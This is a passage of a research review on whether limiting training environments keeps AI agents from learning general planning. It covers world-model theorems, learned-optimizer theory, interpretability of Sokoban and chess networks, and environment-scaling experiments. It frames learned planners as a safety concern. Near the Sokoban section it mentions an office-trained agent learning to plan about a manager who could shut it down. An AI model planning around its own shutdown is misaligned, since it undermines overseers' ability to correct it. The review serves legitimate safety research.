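These results are fairly encouraging for narrow training, since small networks with little variety and enough practice settled into something like habits. But a developer who stops training early may be left with a network that still uses the general method, much as fruit flies in a constant environment still benefited from learning until good instincts had evolved. The experiments are also only indirect evidence about planning, because the networks predicted sequences they could not influence and so never had to choose an action by its consequences.

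### What an agent must know to reach distant goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals, each with many steps, must have a world model, meaning enough information to predict what its actions will do.

Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, and its depth, n, is the number of subgoals. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as a maintenance robot having to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times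 the best possible chance.

Let q be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate of q, written q̂, purely from the agent's choices. Its error is limited by

|q̂ − q| ≤ √( 2q(1 − q) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The limit shrinks as goals get deeper or the agent gets more reliable. For an outcome that happens half the time:

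| Goal depth (n) | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The values for depth 2 are useless, because a guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. But at depth 501, even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode the probability to within 0.10. For rare events, the allowed error is larger relative to the probability. If q is 0.01, the limit at depth 51 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.02, twice the probability. If every action has only one possible outcome, as each click does in WebShop, the limit is zero, because an agent with any competence never picks an impossible option over a possible one.

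The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time, and an observer wants to discover this from the robot's choices alone. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. The robot can either beep and then open the door on at most k of its next 25 pushes, or flash a light and then open it on more than k. The robot can't control how often the door opens, so it can only choose the likelier alternative, and its first action reveals the choice.

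The observer then repeats the question with larger and larger values of k. At k = 17, the door has a 51% chance of opening more than 17 times, so a perfect robot still flashes. At k = 18, the door has a 66% chance of opening at most 18 times, so the robot beeps. The robot switches at 18, and the method of Richens and colleagues subtracts a half and divides by 25, which gives an estimate of 0.70. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 might switch at 17, where the alternatives are nearly equally likely, and the estimate would be 0.66. More pushes give a more precise estimate but make the goal deeper. Twenty-five pushes require a depth of 51, with two subgoals for each push and one for the initial flash or beep.

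Richens and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. At goal depth 100, the average error fell from 0.156 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.032 for agents with 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents chose their actions by building an explicit model and planning with it. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can extract a model that is known to be there, and doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

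### Many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Even when such an agent acts perfectly, its behaviour places no limit on the error, so an observer can learn nothing from it about any individual q.

An agent with only immediate goals needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. The proof uses a world in which all actions have identical effects. Every choice is then equally good for every immediate goal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value of q from 0 to 1. Such an agent might still have a world model, for instance from pretraining, but it doesn't need one to succeed.

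The first theorem concerns a single environment whose rules never change. A developer could train an agent in one simulated office, with the same rooms and software every day, and still make a world model necessary by requiring success at many long-horizon goals there. In principle, the model would then contain enough information to work out a good policy for any goal in that office, including goals the agent was never trained to pursue. Limiting the number of environments would not prevent this, but shortening the horizon or narrowing the range of goals could help, because both weaken the conditions that make a world model necessary.

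The theorem implies little about a WebShop agent. Its goals are all short purchases, which an agent can make well without being able to handle either-or goals about what each button does. The proof relies on that ability, so it doesn't apply here.

### Randomness, hidden information and gaps

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For an agent that randomizes, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent could otherwise choose between the two alternatives by tossing a fair coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. The limit on the error is also looser. With q = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 51, it is about 0.19, compared with 0.11 for an agent that never randomizes.

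The extension to hidden information is weaker than it sounds. The goals still refer to the true state of the world, even when the agent can't see it, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell. Because there is no time limit, it can wander at random until it reaches the right place, and it needs knowledge only for its first choice. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if goals refer to what the agent observes. In a world where every state looks the same, an agent can be perfect at such goals while knowing nothing about how the world works. Shopping agents work from page text, so this version may often be more relevant.

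Cifuentes also shows that very simple goals can be enough. The sticky-door goals combine a huge number of possible sequences of successes and failures, while the simpler goals offer just two. For example, a robot might have to either open the door three times in a row or fail to open it once. If a perfect agent prefers three openings, q must be at least 0.68. If it also prefers one failure to four openings, q can be at most 0.72, so two choices are enough to locate q quite closely. A developer hoping to prevent a world model by removing goals would therefore have to remove a great many.

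Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no real agent is so uniformly good. They prove that for any failure rate below 100%, an imperfect agent that decides only from its current state and goal will fail more often than that on some goal, though the goal may be very deep. This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which requires reliability only up to a fixed depth, but it suggests that real agents' world models will be patchy.

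Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. If an agent reliably handles goals that depend only on a particular door, its behaviour implies an accurate estimate for that door, even if its estimates for the rest of the building are poor. They tried this in a maze with 625 states, using an agent that planned with a model it had built from limited experience. The agent found efficient routes to a key and a door placed where it had passed the test, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper where it had failed. A narrowly trained agent might have similar gaps, with an excellent model of logging in and checking out and a very poor one of everything else. The test can find such gaps only if the true probabilities are known independently.

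### New goals and new environments

Theory gives the proposal more support on the question of how far an agent's competence reaches. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that makes good decisions after a wide enough range of distribution shifts, which are differences between the situations in training and those that come later, must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. The closer its decisions are to optimal, the more accurate that model has to be.

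Suppose sale badges and low prices always appear together in one online store. An agent can predict every page and pursue any goal there without knowing which causes the other. Then the staff start adding badges by hand. Prices will fall if the store's software sets prices from badges, but not if it sets badges from prices. An agent that knows only that the two go together can't tell which will happen. Comparing the two theorems, Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals in an old one.

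This is probably the best formal argument for limiting environments. An agent that stays in one unchanging store can do its job without the causal knowledge it would need to work elsewhere, but an agent that has to succeed in many different stores needs that knowledge. On this argument, an agent needs a world model to pursue varied goals, and if it must also succeed in varied environments, that model has to be one that transfers.

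The argument has two weaknesses. Richens and Everitt prove their result for single decisions that don't affect the environment, such as labelling an image or making a forecast, so applying it to an agent that navigates an online store is an extrapolation. The theorem also concerns what an agent must know to adapt, and an agent that never has to adapt may have learned the same things anyway, especially during pretraining.

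### From a world model to a planner

An agent that encodes a world model need not plan with it. Richens and colleagues say that they prove the model exists, not that the agent uses it. For example, the robot at the sticky door could have a table listing the correct first action for every value of k. Anyone who read the table could work out that the door opens about 70% of the time, but the robot only looks up actions. Hubinger and colleagues note that a system that stores a separate answer for every input can never be a learned optimizer.

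An agent with truly general abilities could not rely on such tables. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no network could store an answer for each. A compact procedure that works out the answers would fit in a network. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar reason for expecting search wherever tasks differ in detail but share a general structure. Planning is therefore a good guess for very capable agents, but this is not a proof, because the theorem requires only a small set of goals and a table could cover those.

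Neither line of theory predicts that training will produce a planner. Richens and colleagues assume a capable agent and don't address how it came to be capable. Hubinger and colleagues consider training, but assume it finds the best division between habit and search, which gradual changes to the weights might never reach. If training fails to find a planner, the agent may perform badly in varied environments, and the theorems would not apply to it.

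The theories also leave open whether an agent has goals of its own. In the work of Richens and colleagues, someone gives the agent a goal, and the agent switches whenever that person changes it. A learned optimizer does have an internal objective, but the formula for the best amount of search contains no term for that objective. For example, in a maze where every door is red, an agent would need as many bits of search to reach doors as to reach red things.

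## Can an agent that knows only one environment still learn to plan?

In Hubinger and colleagues' formula, planning becomes more worthwhile as the number of situations grows, and a single environment can contain a huge number of them. Chess has fixed rules, but most games soon reach a position that neither player has seen before. No program can store a good move for every position, so it helps to work moves out during play. Hubinger and colleagues attribute the value of search in chess, Go and shogi to the "diverse, branching nature" of these games. Noughts and crosses also has fixed rules, but a few simple habits are enough for perfect play, so training need not produce a planner. Each game is one environment, so a developer could not find out which of them rewards planning by counting environments.

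### One maze or every maze

Even a single situation might be enough for an agent to learn to plan. Hubinger and colleagues imagined, for example, a maze so long that a general method for solving mazes is shorter than a list of the turns.

An agent trained on one maze can score perfectly by storing the route or by using a general maze-solving program. If every junction offers two ways on, storing the route takes one bit per junction, so a route with 10,000 junctions takes 10,000 bits. The length of the general program doesn't depend on the maze. If that program takes 1,000 bits, it is shorter than any stored route with more than 1,000 junctions. On a long maze, a training process with a strong enough bias toward short programs would produce the general one, which could also solve mazes the agent had never seen.

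Real training somewhat favors simple solutions, but a limit on running time favors memorization, because looking up a stored route is faster than working one out. A large network that has to answer quickly might well memorize the maze.

A short program doesn't have to plan. If all the walls of a maze connect to its outer wall, a person can get through by keeping one hand on the wall, without considering where any turn leads. So a preference for short solutions is a better reason to expect generality than to expect planning. The single maze is only a thought experiment, while the experiments that found planning used one set of rules but a great many puzzles or positions.

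### Built-in search and learned search

The best-known game programs are weak evidence that training produces planners, because people wrote the planning part. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores promising sequences of moves and favours those that turn out well. The trained network suggests which moves to explore and estimates who is winning. In the interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo, an AI researcher, told Daniel Filan that a procedure like this seems very hard for a network to learn.

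*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a network could learn to plan without built-in search. Its several test games included Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had a memory and processed each view of the board several times before moving, but no part of it was designed for planning.

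After a billion steps of training, the best version solved 99% of test puzzles. An agent with a built-in component for simulating possible futures solved 84%. The new network also solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move, and it did well on new puzzles even after training on a small set. However, Guez and colleagues judged planning only by behaviour, so the network might have relied on very good habits rather than planning.

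### Reading and changing a Sokoban agent's plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of a network of the same design. They would call it a planner only if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and chose its moves accordingly.

Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. The team trained probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict from those numbers whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own path. All of them did far better than probes given only the board, so the network itself had already computed much of the answer.

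Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the agent had to wait five steps before acting, its plans became more accurate.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They tested the agent's own path in 200 simple levels and the path of a box in another 200. Each level had a short and a long route, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the probes' pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. If the plans control behaviour, the agent should switch to the long route. For comparison, they tried random patterns of similar strength.

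| Layer changed | Agent walks the long route | With random patterns | Agent pushes a box the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results with random patterns varied widely between patterns, but the probes' patterns worked better in every layer. Bush and colleagues also give examples of the agent revising its plans when walls appeared or disappeared during a puzzle, which never happened in training. This looks very much like flexible goal-directed control, and the agent learned it in a single environment whose rules never changed.

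Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found similar plans on much harder puzzles. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with about 90% accuracy. The agent often walked in a circle at the start of a puzzle without touching a box, although every step lowered its score. Making it wait six steps before moving removed about three quarters of these circles, which suggests that it had learned to circle to give itself more time to plan.

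### Is the Sokoban agent a learned optimizer?

The 2024 study tentatively concluded that the network does not search in the strict sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. The team looked for a record of each plan's value and found none. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later traced how the network builds its plans and concluded that the network is a learned optimizer.

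The network stores routes in what the paper calls path channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square, and a high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Certain connections extend each route one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. Erasing the stored contents of 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 41%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels that don't hold routes. The team found similar mechanisms in four other networks it trained separately.

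Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a learned optimizer requires an explicitly represented objective, so whether this network qualifies depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The numbers in the path channels work somewhat like scores, but they don't record route length. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. Whether it counts as a learned optimizer matters less for the proposal to restrict training than the fact that it compares possible futures and abandons the bad ones.

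It is harder to say how much variety the agent needed. Taufeeque and colleagues trained it on 900,000 puzzles, so its environment had one set of rules and one goal but many starting positions. In the interview with Filan, Ngo says that systems can memorize rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but that they need more than memorization when horizons are long or data is scarce. Sokoban is a narrow domain, but it has long horizons.

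### Looking ahead in chess

Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a network that plays chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural-network chess engine, normally uses built-in search. For *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched that search off and studied the network alone, which still plays very well.

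The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its calculations about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight. They tested this by running the network on a slightly altered position and copying the activations for a single square into a run on the original position. Copying the square of the player's second move (h4 in this example) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. A simple probe also predicted that second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network's weights were random.

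Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of look-ahead in a chess network as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves. The network also considered alternatives, since disrupting the squares in one winning line often led it to choose another.

These studies provide weaker evidence than the Sokoban work that planning can arise from reward alone. Jenner and colleagues note that this version of Leela learned to imitate the choices of an earlier version that used tree search, so its training examples came from a planner. They also chose difficult puzzles, and do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

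Habits and planning can coexist in one network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which one of Leela's middle layers favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Look-ahead was working normally, but later layers shifted toward safer play, and 87% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice. When the team weakened this shift, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A developer therefore can't rule out a planner just because an agent acts from habit.

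A written plan doesn't prove that a model is planning. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model that learned noughts and crosses by reinforcement learning. It wrote out plans several moves long and chose the best move, but miscounted the pieces on the board in the same text. The paper concludes that the model was probably reacting to features of the prompt, not searching through moves using an accurate internal representation of the board.

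### Easy paths and hard paths

Programs have mastered chess, but none has gone on to run a business. *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (Ngo, 2020) treats this as evidence about how hard it is to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of things people can. Under the "easy paths" hypothesis, many environments strongly reward general intelligence, and ordinary training can reach it in small steps. Under the "hard paths" hypothesis, such environments are rare, and most training gets stuck at narrow skills.

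Ngo considers hard paths plausible. Researchers once thought that chess would require general intelligence, but the systems built for chess, Go and StarCraft were each useful only in their own game. Human evolution is poor evidence against hard paths, because only a world that had produced general intelligence would contain anyone to ask the question. Ngo also imagines giving other animals as many neurons as humans have, without their needing extra energy. Most would probably get better at what they already do, but Ngo doubts that many would ever discover scientific laws.

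In the comments, the writer Gwern objected that environments were not what held AI back. Gwern argued that a lack of good simulators had never been the obstacle to mastering Go, and that existing games already offered more challenges than researchers could solve. Ngo replied that this did not show whether better environments would bring AGI closer, but accepted that the case for environments being a bottleneck was much weaker at that time than for the coming decades.

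Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Predicting human text had already given it a wide range of humanlike concepts, and Byrnes thought it lacked the right architecture, not the right environment. Ngo answered that what a model learns comes mainly from its environment, and doubted that GPT-3 could reason. But Ngo conceded that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than the post had assumed.

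Language models have since become strong reasoners, but text alone may not have been enough. DeepSeek-R1, which Bush and colleagues cite, learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. The number of environments is a poor measure of how narrow training is. GPT-3 was trained on a single task, predicting the next word, but the text it learned from describes almost everything people do.

### A planner that knows only the board

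Advocates of narrow training can accept that the Sokoban agent plans but reply that it can plan only about boxes. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent needs a world model to reach many distant goals, but a model of one environment doesn't have to include anything outside it. An agent whose model doesn't represent money, computers or people can't make plans that involve them.

Research on the network's internals is consistent with this reply. Taufeeque and colleagues could interpret 75 of its 96 channels, all of which concerned the positions or movements of boxes, targets and the agent. The other 21 remain unexplained, but the network never received information about the world beyond the board.

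The network's limits within Sokoban were easier to overcome. It could originally handle only the board size used in training. In the 2024 study, the team replaced its output layer with a simpler one, and it then solved 64 of 484 puzzles that were larger in both dimensions. In 2025, researchers made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, which let it solve a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board. Much of its planning ability therefore extended further than its original performance suggested, but these results don't show whether any of it would help in a different game.

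Limiting the number of environments is not enough to prevent an agent from learning to plan when the one that remains has long horizons and many branching situations. The version of the proposal that Bengio and colleagues favour is more defensible, because a single environment can keep an agent ignorant of dangerous subjects if it leaves them out. Sokoban leaves out nearly everything, but a simulated office with email, passwords and a manager who can shut the agent down is also a single environment, and an agent trained there could learn to make plans about all of them.

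## How does transfer change as training environments are added?

The Sokoban agents learned to plan in a single game, and all their plans were about that game. Developers who want an agent to handle unfamiliar settings usually train it in more environments. If narrow training restrains agentic generalization, agents should transfer more of their ability to new settings as developers add training environments, and experiments that vary the number of environments should show how many it takes to overcome the restraint.

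Researchers first ran experiments of this kind on video games. For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did much better on familiar levels than on new ones, so they had probably memorized a good deal. A noticeable gap remained even at 16,000, and agents that trained on a new level in every attempt performed best.

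A CoinRun level is a task in the sense used by Zhang and colleagues, because every level has the same controls and physics. These agents therefore needed thousands of tasks just to generalize within one environment. But they started with random weights, while a pretrained language model starts with far more knowledge, so researchers can test it for harder kinds of transfer, such as whether practice in an online shop helps it in a simulated kitchen.

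### One environment at a time

Xi and colleagues trained single-environment models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters and tested each one in all five environments. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the table gives the change from the untrained model in points.

| Trained in | 3B: gain there | 3B: average change elsewhere | 7B: gain there | 7B: average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online store) | 72.6 | +6.3 | 57.9 | +4.8 |
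| SearchQA (search and answer) | 18.1 | +4.7 | 14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 59.4 | −0.7 | 47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household) | 78.6 | +4.9 | 65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 24.7 | +1.4 | 21.8 | −3.2 |

The 3B model trained in WebShop went from 15.3 to 87.9 there, but gained only 6.3 points on average in the other four environments. Across all runs, a model gained more than ten times as much in its training environment as elsewhere. Advocates of narrow training hope for this pattern, although most scores elsewhere still rose.

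Better search queries explain some of the transfer, and an agent can learn to write them without learning to plan. Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, and both environments involve a search engine. Xi and colleagues show an example in which an untrained agent pastes the entire shopping instruction into the search box, while the agent trained on SearchQA searches for the key details.

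The worst result came from the 7B model trained in BabyAI, whose WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Without that fall, its scores outside BabyAI would have risen by 1.8 points on average. BabyAI shows the agent a list of valid actions at every step and WebShop does not, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent had come to depend on the list. That can't be the full explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. The 3B model's score fell in the household environment instead, from 13.2 to 4.5. Transfer seems to depend on the model as well as on the two environments.

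### Rich observations and long plans

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of a training environment that predict how well skills learned there transfer to other environments. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. The four were WebShop, ALFWorld, a text version of Sokoban with one box, and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory).

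They identified two properties. State information richness is how much information the agent must process in each state, which they measured as the average number of characters. Planning complexity is how hard it is to make a multi-step plan. They measured it as the average length of an attempt, capping attempts at 50 steps and counting every failed attempt as 50. The last column below averages the changes in their published success rates, in percentage points, for a model that had first imitated sample attempts in three of the four environments.

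| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Average change in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

Training in the two environments that combine fairly rich states with long attempts did the least damage to performance in other environments. Realism mattered less. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve finding and handling objects in rooms, yet the model trained in Sokoban succeeded at 13% of SciWorld tasks, compared with 10% for the model trained in ALFWorld.

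All four averages are losses, so "better transfer" here mostly means less forgetting. Liu and colleagues also trained a second starting model, and across both models 16 of the 18 scores in held-out environments fell. Xi and colleagues' agents, however, mostly improved in environments they hadn't trained in. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues had already given their models some practice in the test environments, so there was more to forget.

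Four environments are very few for finding a pattern, and Liu and colleagues call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". The attempt lengths for ALFWorld and Sokoban differ by only two steps. Counting failures as 50 steps can also make a task look complex when the model fails for some other reason, such as unfamiliar commands.

The follow-up experiment is more convincing because it changed only what the agent observed and kept the goals, actions and rewards the same. It added irrelevant details to the observations in half of the training attempts. A household scene might mention that the wall was blue, or that a monitor was showing a random shopping page. With these details added, the model trained in WebShop averaged 17.7% in the other three environments, up from 13.3%. Combined success in the held-out environments rose by 7% for training in ALFWorld and 6% for Sokoban. For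 the second starting model, the increases calculated from the published scores are 20% to 30%, somewhat less than the percentages printed beside them.

A developer could therefore keep an agent in a single environment and still accidentally make its skills more portable. A real shopping site, for example, has banners, unrelated recommendations and other clutter that WebShop leaves out. Anyone trying to limit transfer would want sparse observations and short tasks as well as few environments. They might also turn off written reasoning, since Liu and colleagues found that letting the model think step by step didn't always help in the training environment but was important for preserving its performance elsewhere.

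### From ten environments to two thousand

In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on how the number of training environments affects transfer. They used software agents to collect databases from the web and write tools for working with them, which produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. They then trained models on 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978 environments and tested each model on database work, web search, tool use over several turns of conversation, and airline customer service.

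The average score rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with all of them. The gains from 10 to 100 environments and from 100 to 500 were large, and further additions helped less and less. The web search score rose from 7% to 47%, which accounts for half of the total improvement. Agents trained on all the environments still did badly on some separate tests, where the 8-billion-parameter version completed 4.4% of tasks in the code-hosting service GitHub and 3.6% in the note-taking program Notion, compared with zero for the untrained model.

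Transfer appears to increase with the number of environments, but the amount of training may have increased too. The description of the experiment doesn't say whether Dong and colleagues kept the total amount of training data constant. If a model trained in 1,000 environments also practised on more tasks than one trained in 10, some of its advantage came from the extra practice. Many of the environments were based on specifications of real tool servers, so the later additions may also have included some that closely resembled the tests.

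In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of adding environments from the effect of adding training data. Their agents operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A stronger model completed tasks in mock websites, and a smaller model then learned to imitate its successful attempts. One version of the smaller model learned from 3,000 attempts in 10 environments, a second from 3,000 attempts in 80, and a third from 6,000 attempts in 80. Each version was tested on tasks in ordinary desktop software.

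Going from 10 environments to 80 with the same amount of data brought what Wang and colleagues call a "modest improvement". Doubling the data to 6,000 attempts then brought a substantially larger one. They conclude that more data cannot substitute for more environments, but they didn't test this, because they never trained a model on 6,000 attempts in 10 environments. Their results suggest that much of the benefit usually credited to environment scaling might come from extra practice. They also trained the models by imitation, which may respond differently to variety than reinforcement learning does, only because repeating the comparison with reinforcement learning would have been too expensive.

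The main models were trained with reinforcement learning in more than 80 environments. The smaller one improved by 7.6 points on the desktop test, whose programs overlap with the training environments, and by 3.7 points on copies of websites that were not in training. The larger one improved by 10.4 points on the desktop test and 2.0 points on the websites. Even with this many environments, both models improved much more on familiar kinds of software.

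Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ENVFACTORY*, report a third curve, for models trained to use tools in 50, 75 and 85 environments. Scores rose at each step, but they rose more from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85, which the researchers read as a sign of diminishing returns. However, the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would probably have been smaller even if every environment had been equally useful.

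### The same tasks through different software

An agent's harness is the software that connects the model to its surroundings. It supplies the instructions, presents the tools, returns results and controls how much of the history the model can see. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song et al., 2026) varied the harness while keeping the tasks the same. The harness had five parts, with three versions of each, giving 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations. Some models trained with a single combination and others with 18, chosen so that every pair of versions from different parts appeared together equally often.

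The researchers then tested the models on new tasks, using 18 other combinations and Anthropic's Claude Code, a harness none of the models had trained with. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 21.9% before training, 29.8% after training with one harness, and 39.0% after training with 18. With a different training algorithm, variety helped less, 36.9% against 33.9%. On professional office tasks in Claude Code, training with one harness lowered the model's score from 6.8% to 5.8%, while training with 18 raised it to 14.8%.

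Bai and colleagues distinguish adding harnesses from adding environments. Under Zhang and colleagues' definitions, however, each new harness creates a new environment, because a new tool interface changes the actions available to an agent and a new way of reporting results changes its observations. Harnesses are also very easy to add. A developer restricted to training in one office simulation could run it through 18 harnesses and get much of the transfer that the restriction was meant to prevent.

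### When more environments make an agent worse

Adding more training environments doesn't always help. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) assembled 200 visual environments, including mazes, board games and logic puzzles. They reserved 30 for testing and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on larger and larger sets of the others, with 256 practice samples for each environment. Success in the held-out environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. In the environments used for training, success peaked at 66.3% with 40 and fell to 42.1% with 160, even though the model had practised each one just as much.

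Negative transfer occurs when training in one environment harms performance in another. Zhu and colleagues studied it with six puzzles. Training on rotating a grid of numbers raised accuracy on a related spiral puzzle from 18.8% to 45.8%, slightly more than training on the spiral puzzle itself did. But training on questions about noughts and crosses lowered accuracy at rotation from 25.0% to 22.1%. Six models that each trained on one puzzle averaged 48.4% on their own puzzles, while one model trained on all six averaged 43.2%. On a small sudoku, the model trained only on that puzzle scored 72.9%, and the model trained on all six scored 59.1%.

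The cause lies in how training changes the weights. Each environment has its own gradient, the direction in which its average score rises fastest. Training in two environments moves the weights along the average of the two gradients. The cosine of the angle between them measures how well they agree, from 1 when they point the same way to −1 when they are opposite. If both gradients have length 1 and the step size is α, then each environment's score changes in one small step by about

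α(1 + cosine) / 2

Suppose α is 0.1. When the gradients point in the same direction, both scores rise by 0.1 per step, as much as if the model were trained in each environment separately. When the gradients are unrelated (cosine 0), both scores rise by 0.05. At a cosine of −0.6, they rise by only 0.02. Using only the first environment's gradient at that cosine would raise the first score by 0.1 and lower the second by 0.06. When a model trains in 160 environments, each update combines all their gradients, and a few large ones can shift the update enough to lower many other scores.

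This kind of conflict depends on how the agent perceives an environment as well as on its rules. When Zhu and colleagues made text versions of the same six puzzles, the mixed model averaged 69.5%, close to the separate models' 70.4%. The gradients for the picture versions were more extreme, and some pairs strongly opposed each other.

A developer can avoid much of the harm by choosing environments well. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to identify the abilities used in attempts at each environment, such as locating a target. They then picked environments that added new abilities, penalizing repetition and conflicting gradients. A model trained on the 30 they picked beat a model trained on all 170, which had 5.7 times as much data. In held-out environments, it succeeded at 21.0% of single-turn tasks, compared with 20.5%, and scored 12.2 on multi-turn tasks, compared with 9.8. Without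 the penalty for conflicting gradients, the multi-turn score fell to 6.8, lower than the untrained model's 9.5.

The exact peak at 60 environments is doubtful for two reasons. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, so the decline could be due to the particular environments added later. The peak of 36.4% is also far above the scores from the 30 chosen environments, although the paper describes a single held-out set for all its tests, and it does not explain the difference. The comparison between 30 and 170 environments better supports the claim that a larger collection can be worse.

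The contrast with *Agent-World* may arise partly because its environments have more in common. Nearly all of them involve calling a tool, reading its reply and keeping track of a database, so improvement in one is likely to help in others. A sliding-block puzzle and a poker game share less. Visual input alone doesn't explain the difference, because the agents in *CUA-GYM* also work from screen images and did better with 80 environments than with 10.

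Negative transfer makes agents worse at their intended jobs as well as in new settings, so developers have a strong reason to remove it. Advocates of narrow training therefore cannot rely on it much to limit generalization.

### How few environments would be few enough?

To restrain generalization, a limit on environments would have to be low enough that little transferred. None of these experiments found such a threshold. In Dong and colleagues' results, the steepest gains come before 500 environments, so a limit of 500 would prevent only the smaller gains that follow. A limit of about 10 would prevent far more. But Xi and colleagues' models gained about three points in other environments after training in only one, and Bai and colleagues saw an eight-point gain in unfamiliar harnesses after training with a single harness.

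The model trained in no environments already scored 18.4%, nearly half the score of the model trained in all 1,978. That ability came from earlier training, mostly on text, so limiting environments in the last stage would not remove it.

A limit would also need a sensible unit, and the number of environments is a poor one. Xu and colleagues compared their models with others built from the same 8-billion-parameter base. The table shows average scores across a range of tool-use tests.

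| Training collection | Environments | Training tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 29.2 |
| Agent World Model | 526 | 3,315 | 28.7 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 32.7 |
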